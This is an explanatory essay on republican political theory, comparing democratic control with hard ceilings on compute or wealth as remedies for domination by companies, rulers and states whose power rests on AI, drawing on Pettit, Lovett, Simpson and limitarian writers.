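# Democratic control or hard ceilings: two remedies for domination by actors empowered by AI

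## What is domination, and what are the two remedies for it?

Democratic control and hard ceilings are two remedies for domination by actors, such as companies, rulers or states, whose power over others rests largely on the artificial intelligence (AI) they command. Democratic control lets the actor keep its power but gives the public a say in how the actor uses it. A hard ceiling limits how much power the actor may hold. The idea of domination behind both remedies comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that runs from ancient Rome through the English and American revolutions and is unrelated to the American Republican Party. Republicans in this tradition think people are free only when they have no master. Their stock example is a slave with a kind master, whom they consider unfree despite the master's kindness.

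Republicans equate freedom with non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to treat you more or less as they please, whether or not they would use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the idea with a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone, though the law lets him whip them on a whim. If freedom is non-interference, so that people are free as long as nobody actually obstructs their choices, his slaves are fairly free, and freer than the slaves of a brutal master. A slave who learns to stay on his master's good side even gains freedom over the years. Many people find this hard to accept, since the slave's life has improved but he still does as he likes only while the master lets him. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

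An old objection, which goes back at least to William Paley in 1785, is that non-domination is just an obscure name for *secure* non-interference. On this view, people want a low chance that anyone will interfere with them. Republicans reply that a kind master can lower that chance as much as a good law can, but is still a master. Advice books for princes tried to improve the master's character, whereas republicans want to curb his power or his subjects' dependence on him. The dispute matters for AI because the decency of the people who run a company would do much to settle Paley's worry but nothing to settle the republican one.

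### What counts as domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit's current definition of domination, in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), is that one agent dominates another in a choice insofar as it can interfere in that choice at will, or more or less at will. Interference means removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these, so deception and manipulation count as well as force. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her speak at election time. The employer still dominates her because she speaks only with the employer's permission.

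An older formulation, in Pettit (2010), *Liberdade como antipoder*, the Portuguese translation of "Freedom as Antipower" (1996), sets stricter conditions on the dominator's power. The dominator must be able to interfere "with impunity", which means the victim cannot retaliate, no authority will punish the act and nobody can demand a justification. He must also be able to interfere "at will", without waiting for any circumstance that would make it legitimate. Both conditions come in degrees, and the reach of the power also varies. A husband may dominate his wife only at home, and an employer may dominate his staff only at work.

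The capacity to interfere has to be ready for use. Pettit illustrates this with an old joke about a man who, asked whether he plays the piano, says he doesn't know because he has never tried. An undeveloped capacity like his gives no one power over others. The 2026 paper makes the same distinction in reply to Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who argues that the republican idea counts too much as domination. Any group of people might band together against you, Kolodny reasons, so if bare possibility is enough, domination is everywhere and no institution could end it. Pettit replies that a scattered crowd unaware of its joint strength is not an agent with a power to interfere. It might become one, and people should worry about that in proportion to its probability, but they already have a grievance against an agent that can interfere now, however unlikely it is to act.

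The reply is a good one. It implies that a company dominates people today if its AI systems already let it interfere in their lives at will, but not if it merely might build such systems in two years. The case for restraining the company before it has those systems therefore has to rest on risk.

Pettit has changed one word of the definition. His book *Republicanism* (1997) spoke of "arbitrary" power. As Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* points out, even a calm and predictable master has arbitrary power if nothing compels him to heed the interests and ideas of those beneath him. But some readers took the word to mean capricious, and others took it to mean wrongful. On the second reading, nobody could tell who was unfree without first settling which uses of power were just. Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he made the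 switch for clarity and did not change his view.

Republicans disagree about what kind of control stops power from being dominating. Suppose Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice, however hard she begs. When Bob refuses her that evening, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is acting on her terms. Pettit generalises from cases like this one that power stops being dominating when the people subject to it control it. Other republicans, including Frank Lovett, think it is enough that effective and publicly known rules bind the powerful, whoever wrote the rules. A company that kept to strict rules that its users had no part in making would pass Lovett's test, but it would pass Pettit's only if they controlled the rules.

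Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* also distinguishes private domination (*dominium*), by other people or by the companies, churches and associations they form, from public domination (*imperium*), by the state. A state strong enough to protect its citizens from each other is probably strong enough to dominate them itself.

On this account, companies and states themselves count as dominators, which is one reason to prefer it here to Kolodny's alternative. Kolodny objects to subordination, the ranking of one person beneath another, and holds that a person cannot rank beneath a collective body. He can still object to the power of the individuals who run a company or a state. But on Pettit's reading, even their power subordinates nobody if they neither exercise nor endorse it and the weaker party does not submit, which would be rather lenient on a kindly master.

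### Pettit's ways of removing it

The 1997 book describes two strategies against domination. Reciprocal power makes the parties' resources more equal, so that each can resist interference by the other or punish it. Constitutional provision sets up an authority that takes away others' uncontrolled power. For AI, reciprocal power might mean that rivals or the public obtain systems nearly as good as the leader's, and constitutional provision might mean a regulator with the power to enforce its rules.

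Pettit's antipower article gives the reasoning behind both remedies. If the weak come to dominate the strong, the problem has only moved. But Pettit holds that domination can be reduced, not just spread more evenly, because power isn't a fixed sum. Suppose X can hurt Y in one way and Y can hurt X in another. Each can then retaliate against interference, so neither can interfere with impunity and neither dominates. Or suppose an authority would punish X for interfering with Y. X then loses its power over Y, and the authority doesn't gain such power over X as long as it can act only on conditions fixed by law and its decisions can be appealed, which Pettit himself calls a big condition.

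Pettit then sorts the practical measures into three groups. The first protects the weak, chiefly through criminal justice and laws that no passing majority can alter. The second regulates the strong. The third empowers the weak by giving them resources such as education, social security, health insurance and legal aid. In his view, the chance to interfere arbitrarily always comes from a difference in effective resources, and all these measures are ways of offsetting that difference. He leaves the question of which mix works best to empirical research and warns that some measures may backfire.

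A ceiling on the strong fits most naturally under regulation, which Pettit describes in two slightly different ways. He speaks of regulating the *use* the powerful make of their resources, and a little later of regulating the resources themselves. Most of his economic examples concern use: rules against unfair dismissal, child labour, dangerous workplaces and insider dealing. Several of his political examples limit what anyone may hold, or for how long. A term limit is the clearest case, since it applies equally to good and bad presidents. The separation of powers similarly keeps certain powers out of any single office. His rules against monopoly power could be of either kind, depending on whether they restrict what a monopolist does or stop a firm from becoming one.

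Ceilings are therefore compatible with republicanism. They serve both of the 1997 strategies, because a ceiling narrows the gap in resources by limiting those who have the most, while empowerment narrows it by raising those who have less, and a ceiling needs an authority to enforce it. But Pettit does not make the ceiling a general rule for private power. He considers people sufficiently protected if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and he accepts that some citizens may pass that test while others own yachts and private planes. Some republicans go further and argue for a limit on wealth itself.

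### One company, two remedies

Suppose hospitals, banks and ministries run on one AI company's systems, and no rival has anything close. So far the company has kept its prices fair, cut nobody off and never tuned its models to mislead users. Anyone who cares only about non-interference has nothing to complain about yet. But tomorrow the company could cut off a customer's access, charge a punitive price or tune its models to give slanted answers. These correspond closely to Pettit's forms of interference, which are removing an option, replacing it with a worse one and misrepresenting it. If the company could do any of this with impunity, it already dominates its customers. They might not know it, because although Pettit thinks people can usually tell when someone has power over them, he allows one exception, which is manipulation behind the scenes.

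The good record perhaps counts for a little. In the antipower article, Pettit considers a powerful person who is something of a saint. If the saint acknowledges a standard that others can cite against him, his power over them is somewhat less intense. If he merely has gentle inclinations, his power is just as intense as before. By this reasoning, a company with a public charter dominates slightly less than one whose founders are simply nice people. But reproach is a mild penalty, and people can't rely much on a charter that the company can rewrite on its own.

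Under *democratic control*, the company keeps its models, its chips and its lead, while the public gains the means to direct, contest and sanction what it does with them. This requires accountability, meaning that the company must disclose and justify its conduct to a body that can impose consequences. It also requires contestation, meaning that those affected can challenge a decision before a body that can change it. A hospital facing a cut-off, for example, could have the decision reversed. If the arrangements work, the company is as powerful as before, but its power is no longer uncontrolled. Because the company has a clean record, the sanctions are rarely used.

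A *hard ceiling* is a fixed limit on how much power one actor may hold, regardless of how the actor behaves. For example, a rule might bar any company from controlling more than a certain share of the world's AI compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI. A company over the limit would have to sell the excess or switch it off, even if it had behaved better than a company just under the limit, which could keep all its compute. Many people will dislike this, and they have a point, because the public loses whatever good the excess compute was doing. The republican reply is that good conduct doesn't answer a complaint about power, as in the case of the kindly master and his slaves.

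Control is still needed under a ceiling, because a company well under the limit can dominate its own staff or a town that depends on it. Democratic control also relies on limits on power. In Pettit's scheme for keeping a government in check, elections and legal challenges arm the people, while checks and balances and entrenched rights disarm the government, making it less able to resist. A ceiling could be another disarming measure. The disagreement is over whether rules on how power is used are enough when the holder is very powerful, and whether a limit should bind even an actor that seems to be under good control. Either remedy needs a body to detect and stop breaches, and that job is harder with some actors than with others.

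### Three kinds of actor

Domination by a *company* is private, and at least on paper, the enforcer is a state with authority over the company, including courts, police and the power to legislate.

A *head of government* who commands far better AI than anyone else in the country poses a threat of public domination. The police and prosecutors who would have to enforce a limit may take their orders from the person it is meant to bind. Pettit's remedy for public domination is popular control, which he judges by whether citizens on the losing end of a decision can attribute it to bad luck. Constitutions have also long used ceilings on rulers, such as term limits.

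The third actor is a *state with a large lead over other states*, and the republican tradition has an example for it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a colony that its imperial ruler governs by benign neglect. The colony wins independence, and its new government passes more laws than the old one did. If freedom is non-interference, the colonists have become less free, which seems wrong. Joseph Priestley made the underlying point in 1769, when he wrote of lightly taxed America that if the people of England could compel the colonists to pay one penny, they could compel them to pay their last.

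Priestley located the power in the *people* of England. But a state under full democratic control at home can still dominate foreigners, who have no vote in it. Pettit argues that peoples should live under an international order that protects them from domination by one another and by multinational bodies. No authority yet has power over a leading state the way a government has power over a company. Until one does, protection depends mainly on reciprocal power, which means other states having enough power of their own to deter interference.

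## Is power harmless once the people control how it is used?

*On the People's Terms* (Pettit 2012) gives the fullest republican case for democratic control. People need a coercive state to protect them from one another, so their freedom seems to rest on a deeper subjection to the state. Pettit answers that a state can coerce people without dominating them, provided they share equally in controlling it. If he is right, the size of a power does not matter in itself. A very strong state could be harmless if the right people controlled it, and perhaps so could a very strong AI company.

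### What control requires

*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) summarizes Pettit's view that you control another agent's power to interfere with you if the agent can use it only on terms you impose, in a direction you have the influence to determine. Control in this sense requires more than having a say. A crowd that makes a ruler nervous influences him, but it does not control him if he might respond with concessions one day and arrests the next.

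The example of Andrea's drinks cupboard shows how demanding the definition is. Bob does not dominate her if he makes her wait a day for the key because she told him to. But if he made her wait because she annoyed him, or because he thought she drank too much, he would dominate her on Pettit's account, as Simpson points out, however good his intentions. Andrea's evening might be the same in either case, but in the second, Bob's wishes rather than hers decide when she gets the key back.

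The story doesn't specify what makes Bob keep to the terms. If it is only his promise, Andrea depends on his character, much as a slave depends on a kind master. She needs some control over him that works even if he changes his mind, such as a spare key or a locksmith's number.

Andrea's case is also hard to extend to a whole country, because she sets the terms alone. A citizen who could do that to the state would dominate everyone else, so Pettit asks for an *equal* share of influence over the direction of government. Simpson doubts that a tiny share in a collective decision amounts to control, even if all the shares are equal. The worry is fair, since one vote among fifty million does not direct anything.

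Pettit's 2026 paper addresses this worry by assessing how the whole system treats each person. A state could dominate its citizens by stopping them from leaving, by singling some of them out, or by choosing whatever laws it likes for everyone. A constitutional right to leave removes the power to keep people in, and the rule of law and independent courts remove most of the power to single people out. Elections, scrutiny of public appointments, and challenges through the courts, the media and street protest limit the choice of laws. If all this works, people who lose a public decision can put it down to tough luck, which is Pettit's test. Suppose the authorities decide to build a prison in your backyard. The system passes the test even if some official disliked you, as long as its proper operation would have put the prison there anyway. It can pass even if you wrongly believe that the official's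 dislike was decisive.

The test applies quite well to the AI company that hospitals, banks and ministries depend on. If computing capacity runs short and a hospital loses access under a rationing rule that the public had an equal part in making, the hospital has had bad luck. It isn't bad luck if the company's chief executive cuts the hospital off over a quarrel with its director.

Equal influence must also not depend on the ruler's goodwill. A government that holds fair elections only because it chooses to is still, in Pettit's phrase, "a law to itself". The public must be disposed to resist, by voting, protest, civil disobedience and, in the last resort, revolution, and the government must be anxious not to provoke it. Simpson imagines software that could read people's political preferences from their search queries, browsing records and social media posts as accurately as a ballot does.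 If policy followed those preferences with equal weight for each person, and the public stood ready to resist a government that ignored them, Pettit's conditions would hold without anyone ever voting. Many democrats would find that alarming, but it shows that the theory relies mainly on the public's readiness to resist.

The amount of power therefore still matters, though indirectly. The definition of control doesn't limit how much power the controlled party has, but the public's capacity to resist must match that power. Simpson remarks that because the modern state is so powerful, its citizens need substantial countervailing power. Pettit makes the state responsible for protecting people from private domination and the people responsible for protecting themselves from the state, so the public controls a company mostly by controlling a government that can control the company.

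### Control by rules

Some republicans think Pettit asks for too much. Lovett and Pettit (2019) describe the split in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. One side holds that the person exposed to a power must control it herself, directly or indirectly, while the other accepts control by people who make common cause with her, or by well-designed legal and constitutional constraints. Lovett's test, which requires only effective and publicly known rules, belongs with the more permissive side. Both sides insist on protection that holds whatever the powerful party comes to want.

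Lovett's test has a practical attraction for AI because most users of a leading model live outside the country whose laws govern its maker and will never vote there. Under Pettit's test, the company dominates these users until they gain some share of control, while under Lovett's, a good law in the company's country could be enough to end the domination.

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, use a small game to work out how effective a rule has to be. One player, A, can interfere with a choice by another player, B, at a cost *c*. A interferes when *v*, which measures how much A wants to stop B, is greater than *c*. A slave owner may only have to walk across a hot lawn to give the foreman an order, so even a mild wish to interfere is enough. Someone tempted to lock a housemate indoors faces a long prison sentence, which only a deranged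 person would accept.

No law can deter every conceivable person, so a theory that required this would make freedom impossible. Ingham and Lovett ask whether the preferences that would lead A to do harm despite the law are "ignorable". They are ignorable if nobody would act differently were it common knowledge that A lacked them, meaning that everyone knew it, everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on. In that case, the law constrains A well enough. The housemate would not act differently with this knowledge, but the slave would stop flattering his owner, so the owner still dominates him.

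Power can shape people's lives even when they rightly trust its holder not to use it. Ingham and Lovett describe a wife who is certain that her husband will never use his legal power to stop her taking a job. Employers are less certain, so they don't try to recruit her, and because she foresees this, she doesn't train for the work. Similarly, a start-up built on a dominant company's AI model may trust the company completely and still fail to raise money because investors don't share that trust.

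Control by rules is weak where the rules leave discretion. Ingham and Lovett concede that no legal system could settle every use of public authority in advance, and they give central banks setting interest rates as an example. Rules for AI probably leave more unsettled than most rules do, because the technology changes faster than legislatures can update them, and the company can do as it likes in whatever they leave unsettled.

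### What republicans writing about AI ask for

That lag is one of Hamilton's main complaints in *Digital Domination* (2025), a study of advertising and social media algorithms. Governments move slowly and technology companies innovate quickly and in secret, so the companies end up regulating themselves. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to build a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access to end the bid. Hamilton allows that the decision may have been reasonable, but he objects that a private company decided a matter that belonged to the voters. He also cites research that Facebook facilitated, in which making people's news feeds more positive or more negative shifted the emotional tone of their later posts.

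Some of his other examples are weaker. A man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that targeted adverts won't spoil the surprise, and Hamilton counts him as dominated because he changes his behaviour for fear of the algorithm. Hamilton admits that the stakes are low, but the example has a larger problem. The passage from Pettit that he relies on describes interference as a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and an advert that spoils a proposal looks more like an accident. His example of companies that could slant what millions of people read is stronger. He notes that recent research has calmed some fears about algorithms radicalising their users, but replies, consistently with his republicanism, that the unaccountable capacity is objectionable even if nobody has used it.

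Hamilton thinks users can't solve the problem simply by leaving. Avoiding data collection would mean giving up most of the internet, often including tools people need for work. Those who did leave would still live under politicians elected partly because of what other people saw in their feeds.

In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2025) argues that domination extends beyond online platforms. People's basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that ineffective regulation leaves unaccountable, so these systems dominate every citizen of a digital society, including through applications that look innocent. Maas traces the problem to an "innovation-friendly" approach to policy and the socio-economic structures that enable it.

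On this view the AI itself dominates people, which other republicans would dispute. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone, which would make rule by algorithm potentially less dominating than rule by officials. Pettit's 2026 paper partly supports each side. On its account, a system is an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them, and many AI systems seem to meet that description. But the paper also requires a dominator to be aware of its power. This dispute matters little as long as a company is behind the system and can change it, since the company is then the dominator. Sparks and Jayaram accept that a bank's lending algorithm must not simply transmit the will of its makers, and that customers must be able to challenge its decisions.

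Nearly all the proposed remedies are forms of control. Hamilton wants platforms to explain their recommendations and let users override them. He also wants citizens to be able to appeal automated decisions, and supranational bodies modelled on the European Union to hold multinational companies to account. The LPE Project's *A Quasi Constitutional Moment for Tech* likewise recommends checks and balances to make technological power accountable and legitimate.

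*Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* (Aytac, 2024) proposes the most direct scheme, in which boards of randomly selected citizens would govern the big platforms' algorithms. Aytac prefers this to relying on the market. He also prefers it to ordinary regulation, because it checks the companies without giving governments too much power. The boards would remove an intermediary between the public and the companies. But they would leave the platforms as powerful as before, and a board that decides what a country reads would also need oversight.

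None of these remedies is a hard ceiling. Hamilton comes closest when he welcomes two European laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, partly because they limit the data-based power that companies can accumulate. But he treats them as accountability measures and does not propose a maximum amount of power for any company. He takes his list of remedies from Pettit's antipower article, but quotes only the part about regulating how the powerful use their resources, not the part about regulating the resources themselves.

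### Simpson's objection

Popular control can prevent the state from dominating people only if the public is strong enough to exercise it. Simpson argues that a public strong enough to control the state is also strong enough to dominate any individual, and that Pettit's kind of freedom is therefore impossible.

The argument starts from a premise Pettit insists on, that only an external check can stop a will from dominating. If I have the power to interfere with you, neither my kindness nor my sincere belief that interfering would be wrong makes you free, because I might weaken or turn malicious. Something outside my will has to remove the option or, in Pettit's words, "put it cognitively off the menu". Republicans cannot easily drop this premise, because if an inner check were enough, a kind master's slave would be free.

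Simpson then describes three Masters and a Slave. No Master is strong enough to interfere with the Slave alone, but any two can do it together. In the case he calls *Nearly Coordinated Masters*, one is ready to interfere, but the other two are benevolent and refuse to join in. Simpson thinks the Slave is clearly unfree, because interference would follow if either benevolent Master had a change of heart. Strangely, only the two benevolent Masters dominate him, since nothing the hostile one can do by herself would lead to interference.

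In *Non-Coordinating Masters*, all three Masters are benevolent. It would now take two changes of heart for them to act against the Slave, but Simpson holds that he is still unfree. The Slave would still be wise to ingratiate himself with the Masters, and Pettit treats that need as a mark of unfreedom. Only the first Master's attitude has changed, and by Pettit's premise this doesn't count because it is an inner check.

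A more realistic version concerns a Dalit, a member of the group once called untouchables, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so no single attacker could stop him. But if an angry Brahmin looks for helpers, the Dalit depends on the bystanders not to join in. If every villager came to reject caste, he would draw his water without thinking about danger. The villagers could still attack him together, though, and only their convictions would stop them.

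An obvious reply is that domination needs a single dominator. Kolodny has suggested a test along these lines, without endorsing it. An agent dominates only if interference would happen when that agent wanted it and everyone else's wishes stayed the same. Interference would not happen if just one of the three benevolent Masters came to want it, so by this test none of them dominates.

Simpson replies by applying the same test to a citizen facing the state. No citizen can overthrow a government alone, so by this test no citizen has any power over the state, and there is no popular control of the kind Pettit describes. So the people must hold their power jointly, like holidaymakers on a beach who could form a chain to reach a drowning swimmer. They have the power to save him even before anyone links arms. Simpson therefore adds a second test, by which a group has the power to interfere if it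 would succeed when all its members wanted to interfere by acting together and everyone outside the group was held fixed.

Pettit then faces a dilemma. If people have a joint power just because they could coordinate, the public can check the state, but it can also overpower any individual, as can countless smaller groups. If they have no such power until they coordinate, the benevolent Masters do not dominate the Slave, but the public has no check on the state, so the state dominates everyone.

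Giving the victim an equal say in what the group does will not help. Simpson notes that a gang that turns on one of its members still dominates him even if he had as much influence over it as anyone else. Social norms don't solve the problem either, because norms that deter people rely on other people to enforce them. Simpson allows one possible exception in passing: "Perhaps machines may become sources of unintentional protection." An automatic safeguard that nobody controlled would qualify, but if anyone could reprogram it, that person's power would also need checking.

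Simpson concludes that republicans should stop requiring external checks as a general condition of freedom and return to civic virtue, an older theme of their tradition. On this view, free people always rely to some extent on others not wanting to harm them. If that is right, the good character of the people who run an AI company matters more than Pettit allows, and the republican argument for either remedy is somewhat weaker.

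### The replies

Lovett and Pettit accept most of this argument, including that the people must control the state, that the people are not an organised agent like a company, and that self-restraint does not remove domination. But they reject the assumption that *every* group that might act together is already able to do so.

Lovett and Pettit use the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. No one living nearby could overpower her alone, but any two of them could together. Lovett and Pettit grant Simpson, for the sake of argument, that two of these neighbours, picked at random, would both like to attack her and would gladly cooperate. They say that the two still lack the ability. Each would have to know of the other's wish and know that the other knew of his, and they would need an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a reasonably healthy society they can't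 easily find each other, because anyone who sounds out a neighbour about a mugging takes a serious risk. Until they meet these conditions they are only a *potential* team, whereas a *capable* team has already met them and lacks only the wish to act.

Capable teams do dominate others. Lovett and Pettit imagine a black customer entering a café full of white customers in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of the white customers tells the newcomer to get out, the rest will back him up. The white customers dominate the newcomer even if nobody speaks.

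The distinction also answers the charge about the people as a whole. In a democracy with the right habits, citizens know that a protest against an abuse of the constitution will find support, and civic groups are ready to organise it. They don't expect similar support for persecuting a random neighbour, and anyone who tried to start such a campaign would probably meet with disgust. So the public can be a capable team against the government while remaining only a potential one against an individual citizen. Lovett and Pettit admit that the public may not be capable even against the government where officials intimidate people or where people have stopped caring about politics.

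Ingham and Lovett reach a similar result by extending their game to two players who can interfere with B only if both contribute. Each player who contributes bears a cost *c*, whether or not the other contributes. Even if both think success is well worth that cost, the game can settle into either of two stable patterns. In one, each expects the other to contribute, and they succeed. In the other, each expects the other to stay out, so neither contributes, however much they both want to stop B. On this account, a group has a real ability only if its members *would* act together once they all cared enough. Players in the second pattern would not, so they lack the ability to interfere with B and do not dominate anyone.

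In the well example, the model makes the young man's freedom depend on what the villagers believe about one another. Suppose each villager rejects caste and believes that the others do too. If they all secretly changed their minds, each would still expect to be alone in supporting caste, and the young man would draw his water undisturbed. This meets Simpson's premise better than it may seem to, because each villager is now restrained by his expectation about the others, which lies outside his own will. But if everyone assumed that villagers generally enforce caste, the young man would be unfree even among a few who happened to reject it.

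These replies defeat the claim that domination is everywhere, because strangers do not dominate each other just by being numerous. The replies are less convincing about small groups, including the three Masters with whom the argument began. Lovett and Pettit concede that three people who know one another could very easily agree on a plan, and that the Slave may therefore have good reason to fear and flatter them. But they say that he fears a *probable future* domination, and that the Masters do not dominate him until they have the means to act together. Simpson had anticipated a move of this kind and thought it a stipulation that separates freedom from what made it attractive, namely not having to placate powerful people. He has a point, since the Slave must still watch his manners around the three Masters even if they do not yet count as dominating him.

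Ingham and Lovett also restore some of the civic virtue that Simpson wanted. They call it central to the republican project, because citizens can restrain high officials only if they care enough about the law to do their part when others do theirs. They need virtue to keep the public ready to act, whereas Simpson wanted it to keep the public from doing harm. Even so, republican theory was meant not to depend on anyone's good character, and it now depends on that of a critical mass of citizens.

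Pettit's 2026 paper recasts the reply to meet a further argument from Kolodny. Kolodny says that if the public is what stops the state from persecuting someone, the public need only lift its check and the state will persecute them. Pettit answers that the people are a team with a limited set of ready-made plans, like lifeguards with one drill for rip currents and another for swimmers with cramp. They have plans for electing representatives and contesting what officials do, but none for ceasing to check the government, just as drivers who jointly avoid collisions have no plan for jointly attacking cyclists.

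The comparison with drivers is a little too reassuring. An election already gives voters a plan for acting together, and they can use it to choose a party that promises to make life hard for a minority. Any protection for the minority then depends on courts and entrenched rights, and on enough other people being willing to defend them. Pettit accepts that a people might use its democratic plans outside the constitution to change the constitution, and might come to persecute some individuals. He treats this as a danger to weigh by its probability and denies that the people already hold such a power.

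Ingham and Lovett are franker about what remains unsolved. They write that popular control relocates discretion more than it removes it. Someone has to decide whether to outlaw gambling, and if officials don't decide freely, majorities do. Republicans might accept some domination as the price of having a government, or they might argue, as Pettit does using the example of the cupboard key, that people who rule themselves through representatives aren't dominated. Ingham and Lovett don't take a side. The same question would arise for an AI company under full democratic control, because the company would still have power over a minority of users and a majority would direct that power.

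### Why it matters for dispersing power

How much dispersing power can achieve depends on whether a coalition dominates people merely because it could form. Suppose a company needs half the world's AI compute to be able to interfere in people's lives at will, and a hard ceiling limits every company to a fifth. Any three companies at the limit together hold sixty per cent. On Simpson's test, those three dominate everyone as soon as they *could* act together, whatever they intend. Cutting the limit to a tenth would only raise the number of companies needed from three to five. On this test, no ceiling could end domination, though it could make interference less likely.

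On the view Lovett and his co-authors defend, the ceiling can achieve a good deal, but how much depends on how hard it is for the companies to combine. A few firms whose executives meet regularly are much more like the three Masters than like strangers living around a park, because they could agree on a common plan in an afternoon. A limit that leaves power with four or five companies therefore protects people far less than one that leaves it with fifty, even if everyone complies.

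A ceiling would also need a rule against collusion. Ingham and Lovett give the example of a perfectly competitive market, where all the sellers together could price a customer out by cutting their output. They are physically able to do this, but no seller gains by cutting output alone, and laws against price-fixing stop them from arranging to do it together. Under democratic control, however, the public must be able to coordinate against the state or the company. Ingham and Lovett's example of a consumer advocacy group organising a boycott, which the law allows, shows that a legal system can treat the two kinds of coordination differently.

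## Why do others say the power itself must be capped?

Pettit holds that popular control requires citizens to have an equal share of influence over their government. Some of his fellow republicans doubt that this is possible while a few citizens are vastly richer than the rest, however the law regulates the use of their money. They conclude that the law should limit the money itself. This is a form of limitarianism, the view that there should be a cap on how much wealth a person may hold. It is also the fullest argument for a hard ceiling on private power.

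### The argument from wealth

*A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism* (Icardi 2023) starts by treating public domination as more urgent than private domination, because people's protection from one another is only as secure as their control over the government that provides it. Suppose a queen treats all her subjects as equals but gives them no say in her decisions. If she changed her mind, they could be at one another's mercy as well as hers.

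Control over the government requires an equal opportunity to influence it. Icardi, like Pettit, does not ask for equal participation or equal success. Some people don't care about politics and some are better speakers than others, and neither fact makes anyone unfree. But she argues that very rich people have opportunities nobody else has.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano describes four ways money brings political influence, summarised in Caranti and Alì's *The Limits of Limitarianism* (2021). Money pays for election campaigns, affects which issues reach the political agenda, and funds lobbyists, think tanks and other work that shapes opinion. It also gives the rich *independent power*, which lets them affect public decisions without spending anything on politics. For example, a government may leave the top tax rate alone because it expects them to move their capital abroad if the rate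 rises. Icardi also counts the schooling and connections that come with money as sources of influence.

The evidence that the rich have more influence is mostly American. Caranti and Alì rely on a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that the richest tenth of Americans had a predominant effect on national policy. They also mention a later comparison of several countries, which found no clear evidence that the poor are under-represented when governments form. Its author still thought the poor were disadvantaged in other ways.

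Icardi's argument depends on the premise that formal rules cannot close these routes. A country can cap donations, restrict political advertising and reserve airtime for every candidate. Caranti and Alì think such measures do too little about campaign money and the agenda, and nothing about opinion or independent power. They seem to overstate the point about opinion, since a country can at least make think tanks name their donors. Icardi doubts that anyone could track every use of money for influence, and worries that trying would invade people's privacy. Independent power is even harder to regulate, because there is no spending to track.

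She concludes that the law must limit wealth itself. She models her argument on a comparison in Christian Schemmel's *Why Relational Egalitarians Should Care About Distributions* (2011). If some people have weapons and others don't, a government could let the owners keep them but forbid their use, or it could disarm the owners. Schemmel prefers disarmament, and he thinks limits on wealth are likewise "less intrusive" and "more effective" than policing what the rich do with their money. They are less intrusive because nobody has to monitor spending, and more effective because they remove the source of the problem.

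The claim about effectiveness is the more convincing of the two. An authority that enforces a wealth limit can ignore what a rich man buys, but it has to find out everything he owns, including hard-to-value shares in private companies, and probably what his relatives own too. Some people would rather disclose their political donations than all of their family's wealth.

California's November 2026 vote on Proposition 40 gives an idea of how the routes work in practice. The measure would have charged billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026 a one-time tax of 5 per cent of their net worth. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) reports that it lost by 52.9 to 47.1 per cent and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $100 million to the campaign against it. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s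 wealth tax. It worked*, reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, even though the public could see who was paying.

Independent power also played a part. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax and warned that it would drive the richest residents away. Those who left after New Year's Day would still have owed it, but the state could have lost their income tax in later years. According to Newsweek, the state's nonpartisan analysts put that possible loss at less than $1 billion a year, compared with tens of billions from the tax itself. This doesn't prove that money decided the vote, since economists disagreed sharply about whether the state would gain overall, and many voters may simply have agreed with the governor. The tax was also a single levy of 5 per cent, which is far below a ceiling.

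### Where the limit would go

Ingrid Robeyns, who introduced limitarianism, originally set the limit at the riches line. In *Why Limitarianism?*, Robeyns (2023) defines this as the level of wealth above which more money adds nothing to a person's flourishing. The political community, not the rich person, decides what counts as flourishing. Robeyns calls money above the line surplus. Caranti and Alì give €200,000 a year as an example of where the line might fall.

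Adelin-Costin Dumitru brought the riches line into republicanism. He wanted to use the wealth above that line to give everyone enough to live on without depending on others, and to stop the super-rich from using their money to evade republican policies. He thinks the state can take this surplus without violating anyone's rights because it does not improve its owner's life.

Icardi shares Dumitru's aims but rejects his riches line. The level at which money stops improving a life is distinct from the level at which it starts to endanger democracy, and nobody knows in advance which is higher. Someone just under that line might have plenty to spend on politics, and might accept a less comfortable life to spend more. Dumitru replies that non-domination isn't the only value and that flourishing matters too. Icardi holds that a republican cannot trade non-domination for flourishing, because people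 who flourish only by someone else's permission are like the slave of a kind master.

She would put the limit at the point where wealth gives people political influence that formal rules can do little about. It would be set relative to citizens' average wealth and would be fairly high, since no finance minister will worry about someone only slightly richer than their neighbours moving their money abroad. She leaves the figure to empirical research, along with the question of whether to limit income, wealth or inheritance.

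If Gilens and Page are right about the United States, a limit so high that it applied only to the super-rich would leave a good deal of unequal influence in place, because most of the richest tenth are not billionaires. Icardi holds that ordinary rules work when differences in wealth are modest, so she would probably say that they can handle the remaining inequality of influence.

Robeyns now accepts that protecting democracy may require a limit other than the riches line, perhaps a relative one. She still thinks surplus money is especially dangerous, because people who spend it on politics give up nothing that matters to their own flourishing.

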